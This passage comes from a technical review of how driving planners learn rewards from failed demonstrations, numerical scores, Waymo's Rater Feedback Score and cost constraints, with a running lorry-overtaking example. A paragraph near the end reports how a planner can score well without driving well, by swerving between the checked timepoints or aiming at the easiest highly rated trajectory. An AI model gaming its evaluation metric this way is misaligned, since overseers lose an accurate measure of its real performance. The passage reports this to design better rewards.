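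The test with robot data is harder to interpret. The good demonstrations were 47 drives in which an expert steered a telepresence robot towards someone without disturbing another person on the way. The failures were the 59 rude drives staged in a simulator. Nobody knew the true reward behind either set, so Shiarlis and colleagues fitted ordinary IRL to each one separately and treated the results as the true rewards. They then ran the comparison on new demonstrations generated from these rewards. Over six runs, learning from both kinds did substantially better on the good reward and about equally well on the bad one.

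The "true" reward in this test was therefore learned from the data, by a method that makes the same assumptions as the two being compared. The result shows that the algorithm can recover a reward of the kind it assumes in a problem with 1,401 features and more than 800,000 states. It is much weaker evidence that people would find the resulting robot polite, and Shiarlis and colleagues had not yet run a learned policy on the robot.

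### A demonstrator who wants the opposite

Lee, Choi and Oh (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, argued that a failed drive doesn't show exactly what to avoid, because it may contain much desirable behaviour and still end badly. To give negative demonstrations a precise meaning, they assigned each demonstrator a *proficiency* between −1 and +1. An expert has a proficiency of +1, while a demonstrator at −1 pursues the expert's reward with its sign reversed, and so seeks out whatever the expert avoids.

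Their reward is a Gaussian process instead of a weighted sum. A Gaussian process estimates the value at one point from the values at similar points, and a function called the kernel determines how strongly two points influence each other. It can represent a reward that bends, for example one in which a small gap is harmless in a traffic jam but terrible at motorway speed. Lee and colleagues multiplied an ordinary kernel by a factor that depends on the two proficiencies *l*₁ and *l*₂:

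kernel = cos(π/2 × |*l*₁ − *l*₂|) × similarity of the features.

The factor is 1 for two demonstrators with the same proficiency, so they share one reward. It is zero when their proficiencies are 1 apart, and one demonstrator's reward then gives no information about the other's. The factor is −1 between an expert and a demonstrator with proficiency −1, so a high reward for one implies a low reward for the other. The learner can therefore use all the demonstrations to estimate the expert's reward.

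An inverted reward doesn't describe impatient people who cut in or pass on the shoulder, because they want to make progress as much as the expert does. Behind the lorry, with true weights of (1, −1.5, −2), a demonstrator at −1 would choose C and D 48% of the time each, which looks plausible. But if this driver could also stop on the hard shoulder for ten seconds, which has a true reward of −20, they would almost always do so.

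A learner driver fits the assumption even less well. Suppose a learner attempts A but spends two seconds too close instead of one, so the drive earns 2. If we add this drive to the original four, a driver who follows the true reward would produce it 12% of the time, and a driver who follows the inverted reward 6% of the time, so it is better evidence of someone trying to drive well than of someone trying to drive badly. If the researcher gives it a proficiency of −1 anyway, the kernel treats its features as undesirable, along with those of similar drives, including A, which differs by only one second. A proficiency of zero avoids this by discarding the drive. Values in between weaken the link between the learner's reward and the expert's, but the learner has the same reward and follows it less reliably. The maximum entropy model can represent this directly, with the same weights and less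 consistent choices.

The objection to failed drives therefore applies to this method too, unless the negative examples come from someone who is trying to do the opposite. *Inverse Optimal Control from Demonstrations with Mixed Qualities* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2020) later assumed much less. The method looks for a value function (an estimate of the future reward available from each state) under which the good demonstrations satisfy the mathematical condition for optimal behaviour and the poor ones violate it. The poor demonstrator needs no particular goal, so the demonstrations can come from a clumsy learner. In three environments, the method did better than the same approach given only optimal demonstrations.

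The 2016 experiment used a 32-by-32 grid. Being near objects of two colours brought a reward, and being near only one of those colours brought a penalty. The numbers below show how much value the learned policy lost compared with the best policy, averaged over eight runs, so lower is better. The column with only good demonstrations shows results from an earlier Gaussian process method.

| Demonstrations | Good only | 10% bad | 30% bad | 50% bad |
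|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 80 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 320 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 640 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Lee and colleagues point out that 160 demonstrations, 30% of them bad, gave a better result than 320 good ones. At 640 demonstrations, however, the 30% mixture only matches the good demonstrations, and the other two mixtures do worse. The figures are also noisy. In the last column, the loss more than doubles when demonstrations increase from 40 to 80. With half the demonstrations bad, the method did worse than good demonstrations alone in four of the seven rows.

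The negatives were also synthetic. A program generated them by optimising the inverted reward, so they matched the model's assumption perfectly and included no genuine human mistakes. The table supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a modest share of truly opposite behaviour can help when demonstrations are scarce.

### Mixed driving data

In driving, people rarely know each demonstrator's proficiency. In *Scalable Robust Learning from Demonstration with Leveraged Deep Neural Networks*, Choi, Lee and Oh (2017) estimated it from the data and applied their method to a large unlabelled collection of good and bad drives around a track. The method produced a policy without learning a reward.

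*Task Agnostic Robust Learning on Corrupt Outputs by Correlation-Guided Mixture Density Networks* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2018) also estimates quality without labels, using driving data from people. They steered a simulated car with a keyboard, sometimes safely and sometimes carelessly, and the researchers mixed the two kinds of driving in different proportions. The network finds one main pattern in the data and rates each example by how closely it correlates with that pattern. With 40% careless driving, the resulting policy hit a stationary car in 0.83% of tests, compared with 3.33% for an ordinary network. With 20% or less, neither network had any collisions. This kind of method also needs good driving to be the dominant pattern, so if most drivers on a stretch of road tailgate, it will learn to tailgate.

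In *MixGAIL*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2020) returned to labelled examples but wanted to handle continuous steering and richer states than the method of Shiarlis and colleagues could. They started from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which one network learns to tell the expert's driving from the learner's, and the learner earns a reward for fooling it. Simply training that network to push the learner away from bad drives as well creates conflicting training signals at the many moments that good and bad drives share, such as going straight along an empty road.

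MixGAIL adds a bonus to the learner's reward without changing the network. The bonus depends on how far the car's current state is from the states in the expert drives and from those in the bad drives. It is above 0.5 when the expert states are closer on average and below 0.5 when the bad states are. Early in training, the bonus can discourage the learner from speeding into a corner before the network has trained on what happens there. As the network improves, the bonus interferes with learning, so its weight decays.

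In the TORCS racing simulator, GAIL learned from about 48,800 moments of expert driving. MixGAIL learned from about half as many, plus a similar number from a half-trained policy that crashed and skidded. This design is useful because each bad example replaces a good one. MixGAIL reached 95% of the expert's performance after 2.65 million training steps, compared with 3.66 million for GAIL, and its final performance was slightly higher. When the bonus never decayed, MixGAIL took 3.38 million steps. The proportion of bad examples hardly affected how fast it learned, and making a fifth of the data bad examples was enough for most of the gain. Over four trials with a small remote-controlled car, MixGAIL reached 97% of the expert's performance and GAIL reached 80%.

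The bad drives in these tests were very bad, and their faults showed up in the state of the car. A bonus based on distance would hardly distinguish drive C from A, because C passes through nearly the same states until the car cuts in. The bonus also treats a state as undesirable because bad drivers spend time in it, when the expert may never have needed to be there.

*Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning with Mixed Qualities of Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, removed the need for most of the labels. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, on the expert's states. It reconstructs unfamiliar states poorly, so they used the reconstruction error to give every unlabelled state a quality between 0 and 1. The bonus then favoured states close to high-quality ones. The unlabelled data was 48,000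 moments of driving, half from the expert and half from a partly trained policy. The table shows average performance over three runs, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Labelled expert moments | GAIL, labelled data only | GAIL, all data as if expert | MixGAIL, unlabelled data as bad | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.263 | 0.564 | 0.049 | 0.055 |
| 300 | 0.370 | 0.564 | 0.598 | 0.605 |
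| 600 | 0.637 | 0.564 | 0.586 | 0.795 |
| 1,200 | 0.768 | 0.564 | 0.886 | 0.871 |

Estimating quality helped most with 600 labelled moments. With 100, the autoencoder was trained on so little expert driving that it classed much of the rest as unfamiliar too, and the policy was useless. With 1,200, MixGAIL did about as well even though it treated 24,000 moments of expert driving as bad. On this track, having enough labelled good driving mattered more than getting the bad labels right.

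The estimate measures familiarity, which is only a rough guide to quality. States from the worst policies still received an average of 0.72, compared with 0.98 for the expert's. The method would also give a lower score to a skilful swerve around debris if the expert had never encountered debris, because the swerve would be unfamiliar.

### Learning from recordings alone

GAIL and its relatives improve by driving, crashes included, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road. *Offline* imitation learning uses only existing recordings. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, gave this approach a clear mathematical form for good and bad sets. They describe a policy by its visitation distribution *d*, which is how often it takes each action in each state, and choose the policy that minimises

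KL(*d*, good) − α KL(*d*, bad).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The first term pulls the policy towards the good recordings and the second pushes it away from the bad ones. (This α is a weight on the bad recordings, and has nothing to do with the step size used earlier.)

A push of this kind can make a problem hard to solve, because there may be many separate places to end up. Hoang and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen when α is at most 1, meaning the bad recordings weigh no more than the good ones. Each of the two divergences contains the sum of *d* log *d*, a bowl-shaped function with a single lowest point, and together they contribute (1 − α) times that sum. Everything else is linear in *d*, so the objective is bowl-shaped for α below 1, linear at 1 and an upside-down bowl above 1.

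When α is exactly 1, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, with this reward for each state and action:

log(frequency in good driving / frequency in bad driving).

This reward treats the lorry example differently. Driving along the lane at motorway speed is common in A, C and D, so its reward is roughly zero, while cutting in occurs only in a bad drive and gets a large penalty. The fast but faulty drives don't make speed itself look bad, because the method compares individual moments rather than the totals of whole drives. But the learned reward has no weights that show how much progress is worth a second of closeness, so an engineer can't read or check that trade-off.

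The tests covered 18 datasets from nine simulated robot tasks, including running, using a hammer and working in a kitchen. For each dataset, the learner had one expert run, ten bad runs and a large unlabelled set that contained 30 more expert runs. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a reference expert, the method, ContraDICE, averaged 94.1. Without the bad runs it averaged 78.8, and the best earlier method scored 56.6. Having bad runs was not enough on its own, since an older method that the researchers had adapted to use them scored only 9.2.

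The bad runs improved the average on all 18 datasets, but five of the datasets accounted for about two thirds of the total gain. In the running tasks, the bad examples were random movements or the runs of a moderately skilled policy. They came from the same source as most of the unlabelled data, so the learner could use them to identify which part of that data to discount. Recorded traffic, by contrast, is mostly acceptable driving with a few serious faults. Hoang and colleagues mention unsafe lane changes as a motivation but did not test on driving, and they note that their method assumes accurate labels.

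Other recent methods start with less information. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns from a few undesirable trajectories and many unlabelled ones, both desirable and undesirable, without a set of known good examples. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses undesirable trajectories to learn a cost, which estimates how likely a piece of behaviour is to be undesirable. It then looks for a policy that earns a high reward while keeping that cost within a limit.

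### Finding where a drive went wrong

Several recent methods try to locate the fault within a bad drive. *TW-CRL* (2025) learns a reward from successes and failures, taking into account when things happened in each. It criticises the method of Shiarlis and colleagues for steering away from past failures without fully analysing their patterns. The dissertation *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) objects more generally to learners that push away from every step of a failed trajectory, because they throw away the correct parts and add noise to their own training. Its method, CHALIDE, groups behaviour into strategies, then looks for the points where a failed trajectory departs from them and pushes away only there. In drive C, that would ideally be the moment when the car cuts in.

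Some driving researchers choose bad examples that are close to good ones. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) starts with about 16,000 candidate trajectories, each four seconds long. The method simulates them in every training scene against recorded traffic and keeps failures that lie close to what the expert did. It found at least one such failure for 85.8% of the training samples. During training, each of these failures repels the planner's trajectory only when the two are close. The most useful bad drives here are ones a competent driver might nearly have chosen, which is almost the opposite of what a demonstrator with an inverted reward would produce.

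*RefineDrive* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model, a network that drives from camera images and text, to diagnose and correct failures. For each failure, the method uses the simulator's record to identify when the violation occurred and either which object was involved or on which side the car left the road. It then searches a bank of human trajectories for a safe one close to the failed one, which serves as the correction. The model learns to produce the diagnosis and then the correction. Reinforcement learning then refines its driving.

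For drive D, such a system could supply the time when the car crossed onto the shoulder and a nearby human trajectory that stayed in the lane, which is far more information than a "bad" label contains. But it can diagnose only faults that the simulator can measure, such as a collision or a wheel over the line. A manoeuvre that only frightens the passengers would go into the training data as a success.

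## Scores in place of two labels

The labels on drives C and D show that both are bad, but not how bad, or whether cutting in is worse than using the hard shoulder. A judge can supply that detail by giving each drive a numerical score. The learner can then fit the weights to the scores by regression, instead of searching for weights that satisfy a set of inequalities.

### From scores to weights

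El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, analysed the same method, which El Asri and two colleagues had introduced in 2013. They assume that the judge has a hidden reward for each moment of driving, and that the score of a drive is the sum of these rewards plus some error. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then for a drive τ with feature totals *f*(τ),

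score(τ) = *w* · *f*(τ) + error.

(Both papers also let later moments count for less, which the lorry example leaves out.) The learner knows the features and the score of every drive, so only the weights *w* are unknown. It picks the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Let *F* be the table of features, with one row per drive, and *s* the column of scores. The answer is then the standard least-squares formula:

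*w* = (*F*ᵀ*F*)⁻¹ *F*ᵀ*s*.

Suppose a judge gives drive A 3.5, drive B 3, and drives C and D 0 each. B has no faults and 3 units of progress, so the weight on progress is 1. A then requires 5 + *c* = 3.5, so the closeness weight is −1.5, and D requires 6 + 3*l* = 0, so the lane weight is −2. We didn't need C to find these weights, so we can use it to check them, and 6 − 4 × 1.5 is 0, as it should be. The scores therefore determine the weights exactly, as (1, −1.5, −2). We didn't have to fix the progress weight at 1 beforehand, because the scores set the scale. They also give the lane penalty a definite value, whereas neither the demonstration nor the labels could put an upper limit on it.

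Ordinary IRL requires a driver who chose fairly well and information about what else the driver could have done. A scored drive provides an equation regardless of who was driving or what they were trying to do, so the drives can come from a novice, old recordings or a program that steers at random. The judge has to recognise good driving but need not be able to drive well. Learning from scores also takes less computation, because the learner solves the planning problem once, after it has the weights, whereas Abbeel and Ng's method computes a new policy in every round.

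The drives must differ in ways that let the learner determine every weight. Without drive D, every drive in the table would have zero seconds outside the lane, and any lane weight would fit. In general, the learner needs at least as many independent drives as features. El Asri and colleagues proved a bound on the squared error in the learned reward. The bound is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of scored drives, with a multiplier that becomes large when the drives hardly vary in some combination of features. An efficient general method for producing the drives the learner most needs scored is unlikely to exist, because Burchfiel and colleagues proved that finding a policy with a chosen feature expectation is strongly NP-hard.

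The formula also assumes that a drive with no features scores zero, but real marking schemes often start somewhere else. If the judge adds 5 points to every drive, so that the scores are 8.5, 8, 5 and 5, the least-squares weights become (2.33, −2.30, −3.00). Relative to progress, the two penalties are now 0.99 and 1.29, about a third too small. This can change a decision. In the thicker traffic where overtaking means two seconds too close, waiting scores higher under the judge's own weights, by 3 to 2, but overtaking scores slightly higher under the fitted ones, by 3.03 to 3. Fitting a constant along with the weights recovers the original weights exactly, although with four drives and four unknowns, no drive is left over to check the fit.

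### What each loss of detail costs

People seldom give scores like 3.5. If the judge rounds to whole numbers, A gets 4 and the other scores stay the same. No weights fit all four scores exactly, but least squares gives (1.08, −1.61, −2.16). Relative to progress, the closeness penalty is 1.49 instead of 1.5, and the lane penalty is still 2. If each true score lies within half a point of the one given, only a narrow range of weights could have produced the rounded scores.

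| What the judge provides | Closeness penalty | Lane penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 1.5 | 2 |
| Scores rounded to whole numbers | 1.37 to 1.62 | 1.83 to 2.17 |
| Good (A, B) or bad (C, D) | more than 0.75 | more than 1 |

The penalties are per second, with the progress weight set to 1. Rounding the scores loses little information here, but reducing them to labels loses a great deal. The labels set no upper limit on either penalty, and learning from them requires assuming that progress has value, which the scores had established.

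An engineer could try to avoid this loop by treating the labels as scores, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. The fit then gives penalties of 1.51 and 2.00, but it works only because the judge's true scores for the bad drives happened to be zero. The labels give no reason to prefer 0 over −1 for bad, but with −1 the penalties are 2.21 and 2.96, and the car waits behind the lorry instead of overtaking.

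### A bound on the loss

Burchfiel and colleagues worked out how much harm errors in the scores can do. Let δ be the largest error the judge makes on any drive, and let ε be the largest gap between a score the judge gave and the score that the fitted weights produce. A car that follows the best policy under the learned weights then loses at most

2(δ + ε)

of true reward, compared with the truly best policy. The condition is that the feature expectations of both policies lie within the range of the scored drives, meaning that each is a weighted average of the features of those drives.

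The proof is short.

1. On any scored drive, the fitted score is within ε of the given score, and the given score is within δ of the true one. Fitted and true scores therefore differ by at most δ + ε.
2. If a policy's feature expectation is a weighted average of the scored drives, its true reward is the same average of their true scores, and its learned reward is the same average of their fitted scores. These also differ by at most δ + ε.
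3. Under the learned weights, the learned policy does at least as well as the truly best one. At worst, the learned weights overrate the first by δ + ε and underrate the second by δ + ε, which gives the bound.

With the rounded scores, δ is 0.5 (for drive A) and ε is 0.24 (for drive B), so the loss is at most 1.48. The actual loss is zero because the fitted weights still rank A first. The bound excludes only losses above 1.48, and B is only half a point worse than A, so the bound alone could not have ruled out a car that waits.

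The condition on the range matters when a car meets something new. Spending two seconds too close while overtaking is a mixture of A, B and C, so the bound covers it. A drive that covers 800 metres with one second too close is the sum of A and B, and a more general version of the result allows twice the error for it. After the fit, an engineer can compute ε and see where the learned policy lies. However, δ and the position of the truly best policy remain unknown because both depend on the judge's true reward.

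### Tests with simulated judges

Burchfiel and colleagues tried the method on a satellite photograph divided into a grid of 1,350 squares. They assigned each square a reward by hand: 10 for road, 1 for grass, 0 for dirt, −5 for shrubs and −10 for trees. The scored trajectories were random walks. Five features estimated how much of each terrain a square contained. The measure of success was the value of the learned policy divided by the value of the best policy.

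The learned policy averaged more than 0.8 with 30 random walks, each given one of only five possible scores. In another test, random noise changed each score by up to 100% of its value, and the learned policy came close to 0.8 after nine walks. A harder version had about 63,000 features, far more than the number of scored walks. For this version, the researchers used the LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and the policy reached more than 0.88 with 30 noiseless scores. Performance held up under moderate noise but dropped noticeably under heavier noise.

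The scale makes these results look somewhat better than they are. The researchers shifted the rewards so that the worst square was worth zero, so a policy that never left the grass would still earn about 0.55 times as much as one that never left the road. They also used a simulated judge, a program that added up the hand-assigned rewards and then rounded the totals or added noise to them. The scores were therefore based on sums of hidden rewards, and the noise was unbiased. Human judges may have consistent biases, such as giving every cautious drive an extra point, and collecting more scores from the same judge would not average those out.

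El Asri and colleagues also began with simulated judges, on randomly generated problems with 100 states, where scores were whole numbers from 0 to 10 with added noise. The error fell towards zero as the number of scored trajectories rose from 100 to 1,000. Their comparison with ordinary IRL is more useful for deciding whether to collect scores. They varied how often the demonstrator acted optimally and gave every method the same trajectories. With 300 trajectories, Abbeel and Ng's approach needed a demonstrator who acted optimally in about 60% of states to match score-based learning, and a newer IRL method needed about 40%. With 500, these figures rose to 80% and 55%. Scores may therefore add nothing if most of the recorded driving is excellent.

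The scores in their last test come closer to human judgment. Real users held 1,734 conversations with an automated appointment service and rated them from 1 to 10. The researchers fitted a model to these ratings and used it to score simulated conversations, from which the method learned a reward. After 1,500 scored conversations, the resulting policy had a predicted rating of 8.45, against 8.27 for a handwritten one. It needed fewer turns on average (4.8 against 6.5) but scored lower on completing the task (0.79 against 0.88). Whether the learned policy is better depends on how well the model of the ratings captured what users cared about.

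### Ratings in ordered classes

Regression takes the numbers literally, so the step from 2 to 3 has to mean the same as the step from 8 to 9. A judge who chooses between "bad", "acceptable" and "good" has put the drives in order without committing to any spacing. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method for such ratings, with any number of classes from two upwards. It has three parts:

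- The learner adds up its predicted rewards over each stretch of behaviour and rescales the totals, so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1.
- It sets boundaries between the classes so that the number of stretches in each class matches the number the judge put there. A harsh judge and a lenient one therefore get different boundaries.
- It models the probability that a stretch with total *R* receives class *i*, between the boundaries *b*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ₊₁, as proportional to exp(−*k*(*R* − *b*ᵢ)(*R* − *b*ᵢ₊₁)), and adjusts the reward to make the judge's actual ratings as probable as possible.

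The exponent is positive inside a class and negative outside it, and *k* represents how consistent the judge is. Suppose a judge rates A good, B acceptable, and C and D bad, and that the current weights are (1, −1.5, −2). The rescaled totals are 1 for A, 0.86 for B, and 0 for C and D, so the class boundaries fall at 0.43 and 0.93. With *k* = 10, the model gives B a 59% chance of "acceptable", 39% of "good" and 1% of "bad". The 39% makes sense because A and B are only half a point apart before rescaling.

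White and colleagues used two simulated walking robots and synthetic judges to compare the method with learning from pairwise comparisons. On one robot, five or six classes worked better than comparisons, and more classes generally helped. On the other, two or three classes worked better than comparisons, but adding more made the results worse. The researchers suspect this happened because they had built evenly spaced boundaries into the synthetic judge. In a further study, human participants found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing.

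Later work has used the ratings in other ways. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the original method uses rated samples only to learn the reward, although a good policy should also stay further from low-rated behaviour than from high-rated behaviour. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) train the reward to reproduce only the order of the ratings. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the set of rewards their method accepts is complete and no larger than necessary. On standard simulated robots, their method did at least as well as earlier methods that learn from ratings or comparisons.

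### How Waymo's raters score a drive

The largest public test of scored driving comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling over. The recordings are for planners that turn camera images directly into a trajectory. Human raters scored possible trajectories in three steps.

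The raters first watched the whole recording and selected the *critical moment*, the earliest frame in which the cameras clearly show the event that calls for a decision. Next, a prediction model generated up to 64 ways the car might move over the following five seconds. Software sorted these by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and passed on a varied selection, usually fewer than twelve. The raters chose three. One had to be the best or at least an appropriate response, and the other two had to show different behaviour, which could be worse.

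Finally, they scored the three candidates. Each starts with 10 points and loses some for every fault:

| Criterion | Typical fault | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision or near miss | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking | Sudden or needless braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitating, or changing lanes for no reason | 1 |

The deductions add up, and raters can take off more when several faults occur together. At least one of the three candidates must reach 6, the lowest score at which Waymo regards a trajectory as safe and feasible.

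A rater using this scheme might give A 10, B 9 for its lack of progress, and C and D 8 each. The order agrees with the earlier judge's, but these scores are less consistent with a sum over moments. Six seconds on the hard shoulder break the same law as three, so the rater may deduct 2 points in either case, whereas a weighted sum would deduct twice as much for six seconds. If we fit a constant and three weights to these four scores anyway, the penalties for closeness and for leaving the lane are 1 and 1.33, well below 1.5 and 2.

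The raters could also see how the other vehicles moved later in the recording, and how each candidate would have fitted in with them. This biases their judgements towards outcomes rather than the quality of the decision at the time. Each candidate has only one published score, so the data can't be used to measure how much raters disagreed.

### The Rater Feedback Score

A planner's trajectory will rarely match one of the three rated trajectories exactly, so Waymo needed a way to score the others. Its *Rater Feedback Score* compares the planner's position with that of each rated trajectory after three seconds and after five. Each rated position has a *trust region*, a rectangle around it within which the planner receives that trajectory's full score. The rectangle extends 4 metres ahead and behind and 1 metre to either side at three seconds, and 7.2 metres and 1.8 metres at five seconds. These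 dimensions apply at initial speeds of 11 metres per second or more. They shrink steadily at lower speeds, to half at 1.4 metres per second and below.

Let *d* be the error divided by the size of the trust region, in whichever direction this ratio is larger. A rated trajectory with score *s* then contributes

*s* × 0.1^max(*d* − 1, 0).

The planner receives the highest of the three contributions at each of the two times. The score for the scene is the average of these two values, with a minimum of 4. On Waymo's leaderboard, the final score is an average over 11 types of scenario.

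Suppose the car is at motorway speed behind the lorry, and the raters gave 10 to pulling out to overtake, 9 to waiting and 8 to passing on the shoulder. The planner also overtakes, but pulls out more gently. After three seconds it is 3 metres behind the best candidate and half a metre to one side, which is inside the trust region and earns 10. After five seconds it is 9 metres behind and 0.9 metres to one side. The ratios are 1.25 and 0.5, so *d* is 1.25 and the contribution is 10 × 0.1^0.25, or 5.6. The other two candidates are too far to the side to contribute more. The score for the scene is 7.8.

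The floor of 4 limits what a planner can learn from low ratings. A planner that exactly follows a candidate rated 2 receives 4, and so does one that drives sensibly in a way no rater considered. Bad examples rated 4 or less therefore show little more than that the planner was not near a better one. *NTR* (2026) describes the rule differently, giving the planner the score of the closest rated trajectory. Where two trust regions overlap, Waymo's formula would take the higher score even if the planner was closer to the lower-rated trajectory.

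Most earlier tests of this kind measured how far a planned trajectory was, on average, from the one the recorded car took. Xu and colleagues compared this distance with the Rater Feedback Score for 19 systems and found only a mild relationship. One system had one of the smallest distances, 2.8 metres, but a much lower score than most, while another had a larger distance than many and nearly the best score. The relationship looks stronger among newer systems. Of the eleven listed in *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the four with the highest scores also have the four smallest distances. But FROST-Drive, which has the largest distance on the list at 3.57 metres, scores 7.856, higher than the 7.543 of a system at 2.81 metres.

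Showing that the raters' measure is better requires more evidence than a disagreement between the measures. For the conference version of *WOD-E2E* (2026), Waymo's researchers ran rated trajectories in a simulator where other road users could react, and recorded collisions, progress and whether the car left the road. The trajectory with the best Rater Feedback Score was also the best by these measurements 82% of the time, compared with 51% for distance from the recorded drive. This is good evidence for the raters' judgement. It is weaker evidence of how well the formula handles trajectories that nobody rated, because the simulated car only followed rated ones. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that distance alone is limited evidence of safe driving.

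### Training on the score

A score that a computer can calculate for any trajectory can also serve as a reward. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poutine* with a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text. They first trained it to continue recorded drives, then applied reinforcement learning on the 479 rated scenes that Waymo had released, with the Rater Feedback Score as the reward. In each scene the model proposed eight trajectories, and training made those with above-average scores more likely. Poutine scored 7.986 on Waymo's hidden test. AutoVLA, a similar model whose reward was based on distance from the recorded drive, scored 7.556. Xu and colleagues attributed Poutine's larger gain mainly to its reward, and took the contrast as a sign that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the final measure.

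The comparison between AutoVLA and Poutine can't establish that the reward caused the gap in their scores, because the two systems differ in much more than the reward. AutoVLA learned from Waymo's recordings and two other collections, nuPlan and nuScenes, while Poutine combined Waymo's recordings with a large Japanese collection. The prompts and the written explanations in the training data also differed. Poutine had already reached 7.91 before any reinforcement learning, so training on the score accounts for only about 0.08 of the 0.43 gap. HMVLM, a third model of the same family, used no reinforcement learning and scored 7.736, well above AutoVLA.

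Two studies from 2026 allow a fairer estimate. Zheng and colleagues started several runs from one trained model, which had a Rater Feedback Score of 7.893. Reinforcement learning with this score as the only reward raised it to 8.009 and reduced the average distance from the recorded drive from 2.77 to 2.63 metres. Adding rewards for choosing the right manoeuvre and for carrying out the manoeuvre the model had announced raised the score to 8.060.

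In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) retrained five models on the same Waymo recordings, then applied a score-based reward to each. They trained on 338 of the rated sequences and tested on the other 100.

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 6.744 | 6.787 | 0.043 |
| WAM-Flow | 5.547 | 5.634 | 0.087 |
| Curious-VLA | 5.808 | 5.954 | 0.146 |
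| ReCogDrive | 7.399 | 7.714 | 0.315 |
| DIAL (their own) | 7.696 | 8.211 | 0.515 |

AutoVLA gained the least, even though it now had the reward that supposedly explained Poutine's advantage. (The figures slightly overstate every model's performance, because the researchers reported the best checkpoint on the test sequences.) Lu and colleagues attribute the differences to the variety of the proposals. A model trained on one recorded drive per scene tends to propose many near-copies of the same manoeuvre. If every proposal is a way of waiting behind the lorry, all of them score about the same, and the model gets no signal that overtaking would have scored higher. DIAL therefore generates two proposals for each of eight intentions, such as changing lanes to the left, braking or continuing at a steady speed.

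They also identified two ways a planner can earn a high score without driving well. The score checks only the positions at three and five seconds, so the car can swerve in between without lowering its score. Because only the best match counts, a planner can also learn to aim for whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to match. Their training reward checks the position every second and averages over the rated trajectories, giving the better-rated ones more weight, while the final test uses the standard score. Even so, much of what DIAL learned was specific to the scenes it had trained on. Over all the rated sequences, most of which were in its training set, its score rose by 1.26, more than twice the gain on the unseen ones.

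According to its *Challenges* page, Waymo is holding no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboard is still open. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) has the best published score on the hidden test, 8.135. The larger version of DriveMA scored 8.079, and *SWIFT* (2026), from November, scored 8.005. Seo and Joa's driving model writes out its reasoning before it plans a trajectory. Without retraining the model, they added a small controller that sets how strongly the reasoning influences the plan at each step of generating it. They trained the controller on 120 of the rated scenes, and on 358 others it raised the average score from 8.236 to 8.303. When they instead fine-tuned the model's trajectory generator for reward, the score on those 358 scenes fell to 8.191.

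The recorded drives score 8.13 on the rated scenes that Waymo has released. This is close to the best test result, but the two scores come from different scenes, so they don't show that a planner has surpassed the recorded driving. A score of 8.13 means that raters often preferred a different trajectory from the one the car drove, or that the car's trajectory fell outside the trust regions of the trajectories they liked. Treating every recorded drive as a perfect demonstration would ignore this.

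## Treating bad driving as forbidden instead of costly

Nearly every method so far treats a fault as a deduction from the score. Waymo's raters, for example, take two points off a drive that breaks a traffic law, so an illegal manoeuvre can still score higher than a legal one with several smaller faults. Many people would say a car must never pass on the hard shoulder, however much time it saves. Engineers can build that view into the objective by removing the fault from the reward and forbidding it with a constraint.

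### A reward and a limit

A *constrained decision problem* keeps two totals for each drive, a reward and a cost. The task is to find the policy that maximises

expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ ε.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) calls the constraint *hard* if ε, the limit on average cost, is zero, because the policy can then never do anything that has a cost. If ε is above zero, the constraint is *soft*, and the policy may incur some cost as long as the average stays within the limit.

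In the lorry example, suppose the cost is the number of seconds spent outside the lane, and the reward is progress minus 1.5 for each second too close, as in the judge's scores. A then earns 3.5, B 3, C 0 and D 6. With no limit on the cost, the car chooses D and passes on the shoulder. With a limit of zero, it chooses A and overtakes cleanly. With an average limit of 0.3 seconds, the best policy is to pass on the shoulder one time in ten and overtake cleanly the other nine, for an average reward of 3.75.

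As in the method of Shiarlis and colleagues, a Lagrange multiplier, here λ, brings the limit into the objective. The result is the *Lagrangian*:

expected reward − λ (expected cost − ε).

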